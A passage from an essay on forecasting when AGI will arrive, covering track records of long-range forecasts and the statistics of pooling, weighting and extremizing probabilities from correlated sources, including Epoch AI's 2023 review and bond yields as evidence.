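Superforecasters' accuracy may also fall slowly as they forecast further ahead. In Good Judgment Project data that Open Philanthropy reproduces, superforecasters were clearly better than chance a year before a question closed, and about as accurate as they were four months before it closed. Ordinary forecasters were about as good as chance a year before closing.

The best evidence for longer periods comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that borders would change through war, negotiation or secession.

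Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly but not too predictably, to give the forecasters a fair chance. The table shows Brier scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the three periods. The last column shows the score someone would get if they knew how often changes would happen but not where.

| Subject | Specialists | Others | Overall rate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
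| Changes of border | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Both groups did better than the overall rate, which is encouraging because nobody could have known that rate in advance. Specialists had a clear advantage on nuclear weapons but none on borders. Errors grew with each additional year ahead, by about 0.002 for nuclear weapons and 0.005 for borders, so they were about 0.04 and 0.10 higher at 25 years than at 5.

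Long-range accuracy therefore seems to depend heavily on the subject, and AI resembles both nuclear proliferation and border changes in some ways. Building a nuclear bomb takes years and leaves visible signs, such as reactors and enrichment plants, that specialists can interpret. AI developers likewise need chips and data centres that outsiders can count. But a new training method could speed up progress with little warning, much as a sudden war can move a border.

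The study also covers far fewer separate events than forecasts. The 25-year nuclear forecasts cover 42 questions, only five of which involved a change. India accounts for one, and Pakistan and North Korea for two each because both surveys asked about them. India and Pakistan both held their tests in 1998, so the five changes come from about two episodes. Seven of the nine border changes involved Ethiopia, Russia or Serbia.

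Tetlock and colleagues tested how much the results depend on particular events. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and a nuclear war would have erased it. The forecasters spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. A similar scale could not distinguish a 1% chance of AGI next year from a 4% chance.

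Interest rates have a different kind of long-range record, because nobody scores yields as forecasts. Chow and colleagues found that high real rates tended to come before decades of high growth, using data from four countries with inflation-linked bonds. The UK has sold these bonds the longest, since 1981, which gives it four complete decades that don't overlap. The US began in 1997 and has only two. Growth in these countries also tends to rise and fall together, so there are fewer independent cases than decades.

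Growth came nowhere near 30% a year in any of those decades. At best, the record shows that real rates can help tell a decade of 3% growth from one of 2%. Investors may be good at this and still fail to anticipate something that has never happened, or they may anticipate it early because so much money is at stake. We can't tell which from the historical data.

### How much weight the records justify

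| Record | What has resolved | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project's markets and polls | 113 to 261 events in each comparison | Geopolitics, usually a few months ahead |
| Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament | 38 questions, including the four AI results | The AI results had a common cause |
| The institute's current panel, on task length | Nothing until the end of 2026 | One model release can decide the answer |
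| AI Impacts, on HLMI | None; three revisions | The revisions may share a cause |
| Metaculus, on AGI | None; one median date has passed | The criteria are unusual |
| AGI event contracts | One deadline | It concerned an announcement |
| 25-year political forecasts | 82 questions, with 14 changes | A few countries account for most changes |
| Long-term real rates | Four separate decades in the longest record | No case of explosive growth |

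Counting questions exaggerates how much evidence there is when the answers are related. If n questions all have the same correlation c with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent questions. The true correlation between the four AI results is unknown. With an assumed value of 0.7, they are worth 4 / 3.1, or about 1.3 independent questions. The Bayes factor in favour of the experts then falls from 65 to about 4. Someone who began with equal trust in experts and superforecasters would end up giving the experts' view of AI progress about an 80% chance of being the better one.

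Even that is probably too high, because these are the questions that surprised the forecasters most, and the two groups tied over all 38 questions. The 2022 error also no longer describes superforecasters well. Their median date for AGI is now within three years of the experts', so moving weight between the groups hardly changes the combined date.

The choice between Metaculus and the panel matters far more, and none of these comparisons scores the two on the same AI questions. A reader who gives one three times the weight of the other would need to justify that by the questions each asked or the people who answered, because their accuracy so far doesn't support it.

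## Formulas for pooling the probabilities

Someone who doesn't trust any single source on its own can pool the probabilities from several sources into one. The common formulas for doing this can give very different answers. For example, suppose three sources give the same event a 5%, 25% and 45% chance of happening by the end of 2040, after any conversion needed to make their answers comparable. With equal weights, the formulas give pooled probabilities ranging from 11% to 25%.

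### Averaging the probabilities

The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

With equal weights, the example gives 25%. AI Impacts and Metaculus both use versions of this formula for their combined curves.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each formula gives exactly the right answer. The linear pool is exactly right when one of several alternatives is true and nobody knows which. Suppose someone asks about "Cambridge" and is equally likely to mean the English city or the American one. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance of being true of the other, its overall chance is 55%, the average of the two. The linear pool therefore suits a reader who thinks one of the three sources is right about AI progress but can't tell which.

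The linear pool can't add up separate pieces of evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so each forecaster should give a 2/3 chance that it was picked. If they both watched the same flip, the right combined probability is still 2/3. If they watched different flips, the second head doubles the odds again, from 2:1 to 4:1, and the right probability is 4/5. The linear pool gives 2/3 in both cases.

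For this reason, the linear pool tends to be too close to 50%, even when every forecaster is well calibrated (meaning that events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time).

### Averaging the odds

The logarithmic pool averages odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are o = p / (1 − p), and the formula is

O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × o₃^w₃, then P = O / (1 + O)

The odds in the example are 0.053, 0.333 and 0.818. With equal weights, O is the cube root of their product, or 0.243, which gives a probability of about 20%. Taking the ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this as perhaps the most natural way to think about the formula.

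The result is lower than 25% because the logarithmic pool depends on the ratios between the sources' odds. The lowest and highest sources are both 20 percentage points from the middle one, but the lowest has more influence because going from 25% to 5% divides the odds by 6.3, while going from 25% to 45% multiplies them by only 2.5. If the sources gave 55%, 75% and 95%, the highest would have more influence, and the pool would give 80%, which is above their average of 75%.

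One advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose a new AI model is released and everyone agrees that it doubles the odds. The three sources then give 10%, 40% and 62%, and their logarithmic pool is 33%. Doubling the odds of the original logarithmic pool, 20%, also gives 33%. The linear pool gives 37% if the reader updates each source before pooling, but 40% if the reader pools first and then updates.

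The logarithmic pool doesn't solve the coin problem, though, because it also gives 2/3 whether the forecasters saw one flip or two. It is exactly right if the sources are repeating the same evidence. Tammet and colleagues show that it is also right for two sources with independent evidence if both are overconfident in a particular way, such as reporting odds of 16:1 when their evidence justifies 4:1. (This assumes that both sources started from even odds.)

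Some people prefer to average probabilities. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The logarithmic pool gives about 3%. But if one expert is right, and it is equally likely to be either, the chance is 5.5%, the plain average. For AI timelines, the choice between the two methods depends on whether the sources are more like rival theories, only one of which can be right, or informed people who have each weighed all the evidence they know, and they are probably a bit of both.

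### When a source gives zero

The choice of formula matters most when a source gives a probability very close to 0% or 100%. The next table shows what happens if the 5% in the example becomes 0.1% or zero.

| Formula | 5%, 25%, 45% | 0.1%, 25%, 45% | 0%, 25%, 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 25% | 23% | 23% |
| Logarithmic pool | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized with exponent 1.5 | 11% | 2% | 0% |

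In the linear pool, a source that gives the event a probability near zero can lower the result only by about its own weight, even if there are excellent reasons for that estimate. In the logarithmic pool, a single 0% makes the result 0%, because the product of the odds is zero. If another source gives 100%, the formula is undefined.

A person who gives a probability of zero usually means "very unlikely" or has rounded down. A reader could replace the zero with a small probability, but the result depends on which one. Replacing it with 1% gives a logarithmic pool of 12%, twice as much as replacing it with 0.1%. A reader could also drop the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging the odds, as Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records, did with its members' forecasts about AI. That works for a group of eleven, but with three sources it leaves only the middle one.

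### Averaging years

Forecasters often give years instead of probabilities, so it is tempting to average the years. Statisticians call this quantile averaging. For each probability u, the pooled year is the weighted average of the years in which each source's probability reaches u:

T(u) = w₁T₁(u) + w₂T₂(u) + w₃T₃(u)

To apply this to the example, we need a full curve for each source. If each source's yearly chance of arrival is constant from the end of 2026, the medians are 2216, 2060 and 2043. The table compares the two ways of combining these curves.

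| | By 2040 | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 25% | 2031 | 2066 | 2356 |
| Averaging years | 11% | 2039 | 2106 | 2291 |

Averaging the years moves the pooled median 40 years later, because the most sceptical source's date is so distant. The problem is worse when a forecaster believes AGI may never arrive, because there may be no date to average. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so it has no 90% date before then. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of ever arriving has no median date.

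Averaging years also gives a narrower range of dates than averaging probabilities. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) describes an earlier proof that the variance is always smaller when the weights are the same. This can help, since averaging probabilities tends to produce underconfident forecasts.

Averaging quantiles can hide a disagreement. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates this with two bell curves whose centres are far apart. Averaging their probabilities keeps both humps, while averaging their quantiles makes a single hump in between. If one group expects AGI around 2030 and another around 2060, averaging their quantiles would make 2045 look like the most likely date, although neither group thinks so.

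Researchers disagree about whether it is better to average probabilities or quantiles. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) cites one paper that describes averaging quantiles as appealing and another that advises against it. It suggests testing both methods on each application, but nobody can do that for AGI. Averaging probabilities seems safer, mainly because it can handle sources that put some probability on "never".

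### Extremizing

Extremizing tries to correct the underconfidence of averages by moving the pooled probability further from 50%. The usual method is to raise the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1:

O′ = O^a

With an exponent of 1.5, the odds of 0.243 in the example become 0.120, which lowers the probability from 20% to about 11%.

The right exponent depends on how much of the sources' evidence overlaps. If the three sources all started from even odds, the exponent should be 1 when they have the same evidence, which leaves the pooled probability unchanged, and 3 when their evidence is completely independent. An exponent of 3 cancels the cube root, so the sources' odds are multiplied together and the event's chance would be 1.4%. An exponent of 1.5 treats the three sources as having one and a half independent bodies of evidence between them.

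So extremizing is justified only if there is some reason to think the sources reflect different information. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because people can interpret the same evidence differently, as the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament seem to have done. If all three sources in the example reflect the same charts of AI progress, extremizing counts those charts more than once.

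Moving the average away from 50% makes sense only if the sources would have given 50% before seeing any evidence. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, instead recommend moving it away from the "marginal mean", which here would be the probability someone would give without any of the sources' evidence. The table shows how much this changes the result in the example.

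| Starting probability | Exponent 1.5 | Completely independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 54% |
| 25% | 17% | 11% |
| 50% | 11% | 1.4% |

If the starting probability was 10%, two of the three sources reflect evidence that the event is more likely than that, and extremizing should raise the pooled probability rather than lower it. There is no agreed starting probability for AGI by 2040, so even the direction of the correction is uncertain.

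Extremizing has often improved forecasts of ordinary events, including those of the Good Judgment Project. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested it on a system they built from language models at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system researches each question ten times and combines the answers. On 498 questions, the plain average of the ten answers had a Brier score of 0.114. Raising the odds of that average to the power √3 (about 1.73) improved the score to 0.108. When they fitted the correction to a different set of questions, the improvement was only a little over half as large.

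Alur and colleagues attribute the gain to language models' tendency to hedge towards 50%. Extremizing can correct for this even when the sources have the same information, but only if their probabilities really are too close to 50%. The exponent √3 comes from work by the computer scientists Neyman and Roughgarden. Their paper *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) justifies extremizing for forecasts of quantities but does not cover forecasts of probabilities.

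Extremizing moves a forecast further from 50%, which improves it if it was on the right side of 50% and worsens it otherwise. In 2022, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to four AI results that all happened, and extremizing their answers with an exponent of 1.5 would have lowered that average to about 4%. Nobody knows whether current AGI forecasts are on the right side, so it seems better not to extremize the pooled forecast of AI timelines unless someone can show that the sources have different evidence.

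### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the simplest choice. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* warns that they can let uninformed or malicious forecasters distort the pool, and cites research in which averaging only the best performers reduced the error significantly. An alternative is to give more weight to sources with better records.

If the sources' errors average zero and are unrelated to each other, the best weight for each source is proportional to 1 / v, where v is its average squared error. Suppose source A's average squared error is 1 and source B's is 1.5. The best weights are then 60% for A and 40% for B, and the squared error of the weighted average is 0.6² × 1 + 0.4² × 1.5 = 0.60. With equal weights it is 0.625, only about 4% worse. But if a few unlucky questions made B look better and the reader swapped the weights, the error would be 0.70,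 12% worse than with equal weights.

Such mistakes are common when few questions have resolved. If A is closer to the truth than B on 60% of questions, B will still be closer on most of five independent questions about 32% of the time. With 101 questions, this happens about 2% of the time. The AI results from the 2022 tournament amount to far fewer than five independent questions.

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes the same pattern in real data. Simple averages often beat sophisticated weights that should do better in theory. Forecasters call this the "forecast combination puzzle". In the M4 forecasting competition, an equally weighted average came third for yearly data, ahead of many more complicated methods. A study of forecasts of GDP growth and unemployment found few methods that beat the simple average.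 AGI forecasting has far less past data than these fields, so weights based on past scores should be even harder to get right.

The result also depends on which of several defensible methods someone uses to turn past accuracy into weights. On the four AI results, the experts' Brier score was 0.58 and the superforecasters' was 0.82. Weights proportional to 1 divided by the score would give the experts 58% of the weight. Treating the results as independent evidence about which group is right would give them 98%. Using all 38 resolved questions, on which the groups were almost equally accurate, would give them about 50%.

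Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgment, proposed a way to measure experts' accuracy when the real question won't resolve for a long time. The organiser gives the experts test questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

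Over 20 questions, the true answer should be below a well-calibrated expert's low value about once, above the high value about once, and in each of the two intervals between them about nine times. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If an expert's ranges are so narrow that five true answers fall in each of the four intervals, the score is about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies this by a second score, which rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody gets a high weight by being vague. Experts whose calibration score is below a set level get no weight.

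An organiser could use this method with AI researchers or forecasters, for example by asking about recent chip shipments or benchmark results that they haven't seen. Their answers would show who is overconfident, which the AI surveys don't measure. The method wouldn't work for a bond yield, because it needs people to answer the test questions. It also assumes that people who are well calibrated about last quarter's chip shipments are better at predicting AGI, and the short-term scores collected so far don't show this.

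Without much better track records, roughly equal weights seem the most defensible starting point for forecasts of the same event. Readers may have other reasons to change the weights, such as a source's age or how it recruited participants, and it then makes sense to check how much the result changes. In the example, doubling the weight of the highest forecast raises the linear pool from 25% to 30%, and doubling the weight of the lowest reduces it to 20%.

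### Gains from combining unlike sources

Pooling helps most when the sources' errors differ. The Good Judgment Project found this when it averaged market prices with the traders' own stated probabilities, and the average was more accurate than the prices alone.

Alur and colleagues found something similar when they combined market prices with their system's forecasts. They took 322 prediction markets on subjects such as politics, economics and technology, and made forecasts on five dates for each, 1,610 in all. They then looked for the mixture of price and forecast with the best Brier score and tested it on held-out questions. They did the same for 76 easier questions from an existing benchmark, for which they had already given the system the market price.

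| Questions | Market price | System | Combination | System's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from active markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 33% |
| 76 easier questions | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 87% |

On the harder questions, adding the system to the market improved the score by about 4%, even though the system was less accurate than the market. This is the best argument for including a weaker source in a pool. The 95% range for the system's weight was 12% to 47%, so it probably added information, although the five forecasts about each market were not independent tests. On the easier questions, the combination was slightly worse than the system alone. Giving the system the price had already improved its score from 0.085 to 0.075, so averaging the price in again didn't help. Combining sources therefore doesn't always improve accuracy, especially when one is already based partly on the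 other.

The horizons were short. All 322 markets resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025, and a market could qualify after being open for only a week. A system that searches the news can find an article that traders have missed, and the outcome can confirm its forecast within days. It is much less clear that a language model can add any information about AGI in 2040 to the forecasts people have published, many of which may already have been in its training data or search results.

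The market prices and the system's forecasts also covered the same events, and Alur and colleagues had enough resolved questions to estimate the weights. Someone combining an AGI survey with a crowd forecast has neither advantage. The study supports pooling different kinds of sources in general, but it doesn't show how much weight each should get for AGI.

### Epoch's 2023 review

The most thorough attempt to pool AI timelines is probably a 2023 literature review by the research organisation Epoch AI. Keith Wynroe, David Atkinson and Jaime Sevilla wrote it, according to Future Matters' *#7*, a newsletter issue that called it the best existing summary of the subject. They collected five forecasts from explicit models and five from people's overall judgment. Eight Epoch staff members then weighted the sources in each group by how much they trusted them.

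| Source | Average weight | Range of weights | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors | 50% | 14–83% | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 28% | 8–50% | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Past economic transitions | 16% | 4–29% | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Rate of past insights | 3% | 0–15% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | 3% | 0–7% | 1% | 25% | 88% |
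| **Models, pooled** | | | 8% | 27% | 54% |
| Samotsvety | 40% | 24–55% | 28% | 60% | 89% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 23% | 14–40% | 29% | 63% | 83% |
| Cotra's own forecast | 17% | 5–47% | 15% | 60% | 97% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 12% | 2–25% | 24% | 44% | 67% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 8% | 1–18% | 12% | 40% | 74% |
| **Judgments, pooled** | | | 25% | 57% | 88% |

The two models with the most weight work very differently. Cotra's model estimates how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and then predicts when someone could afford it. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model uses no information about how AI works. It treats past research as a series of failed attempts and estimates how likely the next attempts are to succeed.

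Epoch used the linear pool for the models, because each starts from different assumptions. Each model's weight is then the probability that its assumptions are true. The Cambridge example used the same reasoning, but its alternatives covered every possibility, whereas all five models could be wrong. For the judgments, Epoch used the logarithmic pool, because each person or group had already tried to take everything into account. The pooled median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments, and Epoch did not combine the two.

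The staff's weights mattered much more for the models than for the judgments, which were so close together that almost any weights would have given a similar answer. Applying each person's weights to the 2050 column gives linear pools from 16% to 41% for the models, but only from 54% to 59% for the judgments. Epoch warns that the pooling method affects the results even more than the weights do, especially for the models, and that the sources did not all define the event in the same way.

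To fill in the missing years, Epoch fitted a gamma distribution to each source's known probabilities, as AI Impacts does for its survey, and then pooled the fitted curves. The weighted average of the five models' figures for 2030 is about 6%, but Epoch's pooled figure is 8%, equal to the highest of the five. The difference presumably comes from the fitted curves.

Samotsvety (2023) published its members' individual answers, along with several kinds of average. Atkinson then fitted a curve to each member's answers and combined the curves using a logarithmic pool.

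| Method | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, plain averages | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2041 | 2164 |
| Samotsvety, averaged odds | 30% | 63% | 82% | Not given | Not given |
| Atkinson, fitted curves and averaged odds | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 2104 |

Averaging the odds instead of the probabilities changed Samotsvety's results by no more than one percentage point. Fitting the curves first raised the probability for 2100 by another seven points. The 90% date also moved 60 years earlier, partly because Samotsvety had averaged its members' years while Atkinson read the date off the pooled curve. Anyone comparing two pooled forecasts should therefore check how each filled in the years nobody asked about, particularly for late dates.

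### Whether to pool at all

Some reviewers of the same sources choose not to calculate a pooled number. 80,000 Hours compares five groups of forecasters and puts "some weight on all the groups", but concludes only that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility and that many expect it to take much longer. The review mostly favors building a forecast from the evidence about AI itself. It compares the situation to one in which 30% of experts say a plane will explode and 70% say it won't, where a passenger could decide not to board without knowing an exact probability.

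Leaving the sources unpooled works when every plausible number leads to the same decision. In the example, someone who would prepare for the event at any probability above 3% doesn't need to pool, because even the lowest source gives 5%. Someone who would prepare only above 15% does, because some sources are above that threshold and others are below it. The choice of formula then matters too, since the linear and logarithmic pools both give more than 15% and the extremized pool doesn't. A person in this position who doesn't calculate a number still has to decide whether to prepare, and so weights the sources without saying how.

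Others would pool forecasts but leave out most sources. In 2022, Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's founders, ranked forecasts of existential risk from AI by how far he would defer to them. He put individuals with good judgment who had studied the subject at length first, Samotsvety second and superforecasters third, and admitted that he was biased about his own group. He gave little weight to Metaculus, because it rewards people for making quick forecasts on many questions, or to surveys of AI researchers, because most of them don't see forecasting powerful AI as part of their job. Both reasons also apply to AI timelines, and the inconsistent answers about tasks and occupations support his reason for discounting the surveys.

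A survey given little weight can still change a forecast. Lifland gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and said that a reasonably consistent survey of researchers that averaged 25% might lower this to 70%. In a linear pool, that would mean giving the survey a weight of (80 − 70) / (80 − 25), or about 18%. This is more than twice the average weight Epoch's staff gave the AI Impacts survey, though Lifland hadn't thought about his numbers for long.

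## Correcting for shared information and doubtful sources

When several sources of AI timelines agree, they may all be relying on the same evidence. Forecasters, AI researchers and investors read the same company announcements and charts of AI progress, and they read one another. Someone who combines these sources may, for example, count parts of Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report several times. The report had half the weight among the models in Epoch's 2023 review, which also included her personal forecast among the judgments. A commenter on the review pointed out that Metaculus and Samotsvety had already taken her model into account, and that she and Holden Karnofsky, another of the forecasters, influenced each other in conversation. Chow and colleagues also used her dates in their model of bond yields.

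The commenter saw a "severe echo chamber effect" and responded by giving more weight to forecasts such as the semi-informative priors, which ignore how AI works. Epoch kept models and judgments separate partly to avoid a related problem. It saw the models as a starting point and the judgments as what people believe after considering them, so pooling both would count the models twice.

### How many sources the agreement is worth

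How much the overlap matters depends on the correlation between the sources' errors, meaning how far they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose that n sources have the same typical error σ and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The expected squared error of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent sources it would be σ²/m. The two are equal when m is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

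which is the effective number of sources. (The same formula reduced the four AI results of the 2022 tournament to about 1.3 questions.) Three sources with an error correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4. If each is typically wrong by 15 years, their average is typically wrong by 12.8 years, compared with 8.7 if their errors were independent.

| Error correlation | 3 sources count as | 10 sources count as | 1,000 sources count as |
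|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The effective number of sources cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many there are. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) described such upper bounds as "remarkably low". In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) were also surprised by how little an extra correlated expert usually adds.

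Experts' judgments are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, quote the decision analyst Peter Morris as saying that most experts rely on "roughly the same body of data" and often have similar training. In one study they cite, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because accurate forecasts resemble each other even if their errors are unrelated.

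Economic forecasts give a more direct measure of shared errors. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) averaged the forecasts of random groups of up to 20 people from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968. As the groups got larger, the squared error levelled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and about 60% for inflation. In the formula above, this limit is ρ, so ρ is about 0.8 for growth, and no number of growth forecasters is worth more than about 1.25 independent ones. Most of the improvement came from the first five people. Real forecasters' errors aren't all equally correlated, but Diebold and colleagues show that the formula still describes the results for simple averages almost perfectly.

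Nobody has measured the correlation for AI timelines, because that would require many AGI-like events. It could easily be higher than for growth forecasts. Economists get new data every quarter that can correct a shared mistake, while people forecasting AGI could share a mistaken assumption about AI progress for decades.

Low correlation between survey respondents may reflect carelessness, since careless errors make judges less correlated in Broomell and Budescu's model. If 1,580 AI researchers had an error correlation of 0.1, they would count as about ten independent researchers who had each spent only a minute or two on the question.

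Forecasters can also become more correlated by talking before they answer. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) studies experts who see some of each other's forecasts, then report the average of those and their own. If everyone sees the same number of forecasts, the average of the reports is the same as if nobody had talked. The worst sparse network is a star, in which everyone else sees only one central expert's forecast. If 99 people each average their own view with that of one famous forecaster, and the famous forecaster averages everybody's, the famous forecaster's original view gets about 50% of the weight in the final average, and each of the others gets about 0.5%. Discussion between forecasters therefore does less harm than a single report that they all read.

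The same correction applies to probabilities. In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), fully redundant experts add nothing beyond the first, and the gain approaches 1/ρ as the group grows. For well-calibrated sources that started from even odds, the effective number of sources is the right exponent for extremizing. In the earlier three-source example, an exponent of 1.4 would lower the pooled odds from 0.243 to 0.138, and the probability from 20% to 12%. With a different starting probability, the correction could raise the pooled probability instead.

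### Weights for two correlated sources

If one source is more accurate than another, equal weights are no longer ideal. Let A and B be two unbiased sources with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂. The weight on A that gives the average the smallest squared error is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and B gets 1 − w. Suppose A is typically wrong by 10 years and B by 15, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Then w = (225 − 120) / (100 + 225 − 240) = 105/85, or 1.24. The weight on B is −0.24. If A's date for AGI is 2040 and B's is 2050, the best combined date is about 2038, which is earlier than either.

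A negative weight can make sense because, when two sources tend to make the same mistakes, the less accurate one usually misses by more. B's later date suggests that B is too late and, because the errors are shared, that A is probably a little too late as well. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain that the less accurate forecast then shows which way to correct the better one. B's weight is negative whenever the correlation between the errors is greater than the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, here 10/15, or 0.67. If B is just a copy of A with random noise added, its best weight is exactly zero.

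In practice, these weights depend too much on numbers nobody knows. Only the correlation changes in the table, while the dates and typical errors stay the same.

| Error correlation | Weight on A | Weight on B | Combined date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2043 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 2041 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | −0.24 | 2038 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | −0.64 | 2034 |
| 0.95 | 2.06 | −1.06 | 2029 |

A reader would need a long record of past errors to tell a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.95, yet the difference moves the combined date by about eight years. Mistakes about accuracy can matter just as much. If A's typical error is 10 years, B's is 11 and the correlation is 0.9, the best weight on A is 96%. A reader who swapped the two errors would give A only 4%. Equal weights would be almost as good as the best ones, with a typical error of 10.2 years instead of 10.0.

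Winkler and Clemen studied this instability in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* (1992) and considered it an important reason why weights that account for accuracy and correlation tend to perform poorly. More data would help, but *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) shows that when experts' information can overlap in any way, the number of past cases needed to learn the best combination grows exponentially with the number of experts. If their information is independent once the outcome is known, far fewer cases are enough, and adding experts needn't increase that number. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* suggests that simple methods perform well because estimating skill and correlation introduces errors.

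A common compromise is to set negative weights to zero. In the original example, this means using A alone, which has a typical error of 10 years, compared with 9.8 years at the best weights and 11.9 years at equal weights. Radchenko and colleagues found that zero is rarely the best cutoff. In the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, a better cutoff reduced errors relative to equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. They could test cutoffs against that survey's record of outcomes, but AGI forecasts have no such record.

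The example also shows why a poor source can be worth keeping. With a correlation of 0.8, adding B lowers the typical error only from 10 years to 9.8. If B's errors were independent of A's, the error would be 8.3 years at the best weights and 9.0 at equal weights. Broomell and Budescu cite Robin Hogarth's similar finding that an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be worth more than one who is individually more accurate. This is perhaps the best argument for including interest rates, because bond investors have different incentives from people who forecast AI and may make different mistakes.

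### A low interest rate as an observation

A bond yield can't be averaged with forecast dates because it doesn't give a date. Morris and Robert Winkler developed a method in the 1970s and 1980s that doesn't need one. The reader starts with their own probability, treats whatever the source reports as an observation, like a medical test result, and asks how likely that observation would be under each hypothesis. Winkler extended the method to overlapping sources in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) and found that the answer was quite sensitive to how much the sources overlap.

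In an invented illustration, a reader gives short timelines a 40% chance, where "short" means that AI will soon bring explosive growth or extinction. They then learn that long-term real interest rates are low. If bond yields reflect what informed people expect of AI, low rates have a probability of 0.1 under short timelines and 0.8 under long ones. If yields don't reflect it, perhaps because investors haven't thought about AI or can't profit from being right, the probability is 0.6 in both cases. The reader considers it equally likely that bonds are informative and that they aren't. So the probability of low rates is

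- under short timelines: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35
- under long timelines: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70

Low rates are twice as likely under long timelines as under short ones, so the Bayes factor is 2. The reader's odds on short timelines fall from 2:3 to 1:3, and the probability from 40% to 25%.

The table changes only the reader's trust in bonds.

| Probability that bonds are informative | Bayes factor for long timelines | Chance of short timelines |
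|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 40% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 37% |
| 25% | 1.4 | 33% |
| 50% | 2 | 25% |
| 75% | 3.3 | 17% |
| 100% | 8 | 8% |

Someone who fully trusts bonds should almost give up on short timelines, while someone with 10% trust should barely react. Doubt about the source also limits how much a stronger theory can help. Suppose an economist proved that, if bonds are informative, low rates are impossible under short timelines, which would reduce their probability from 0.1 to zero. At 50% trust, the Bayes factor would rise only from 2 to 2.3. A reader who is unsure about bonds would therefore learn more from evidence on whether investors think about AI than from a more precise model of saving.

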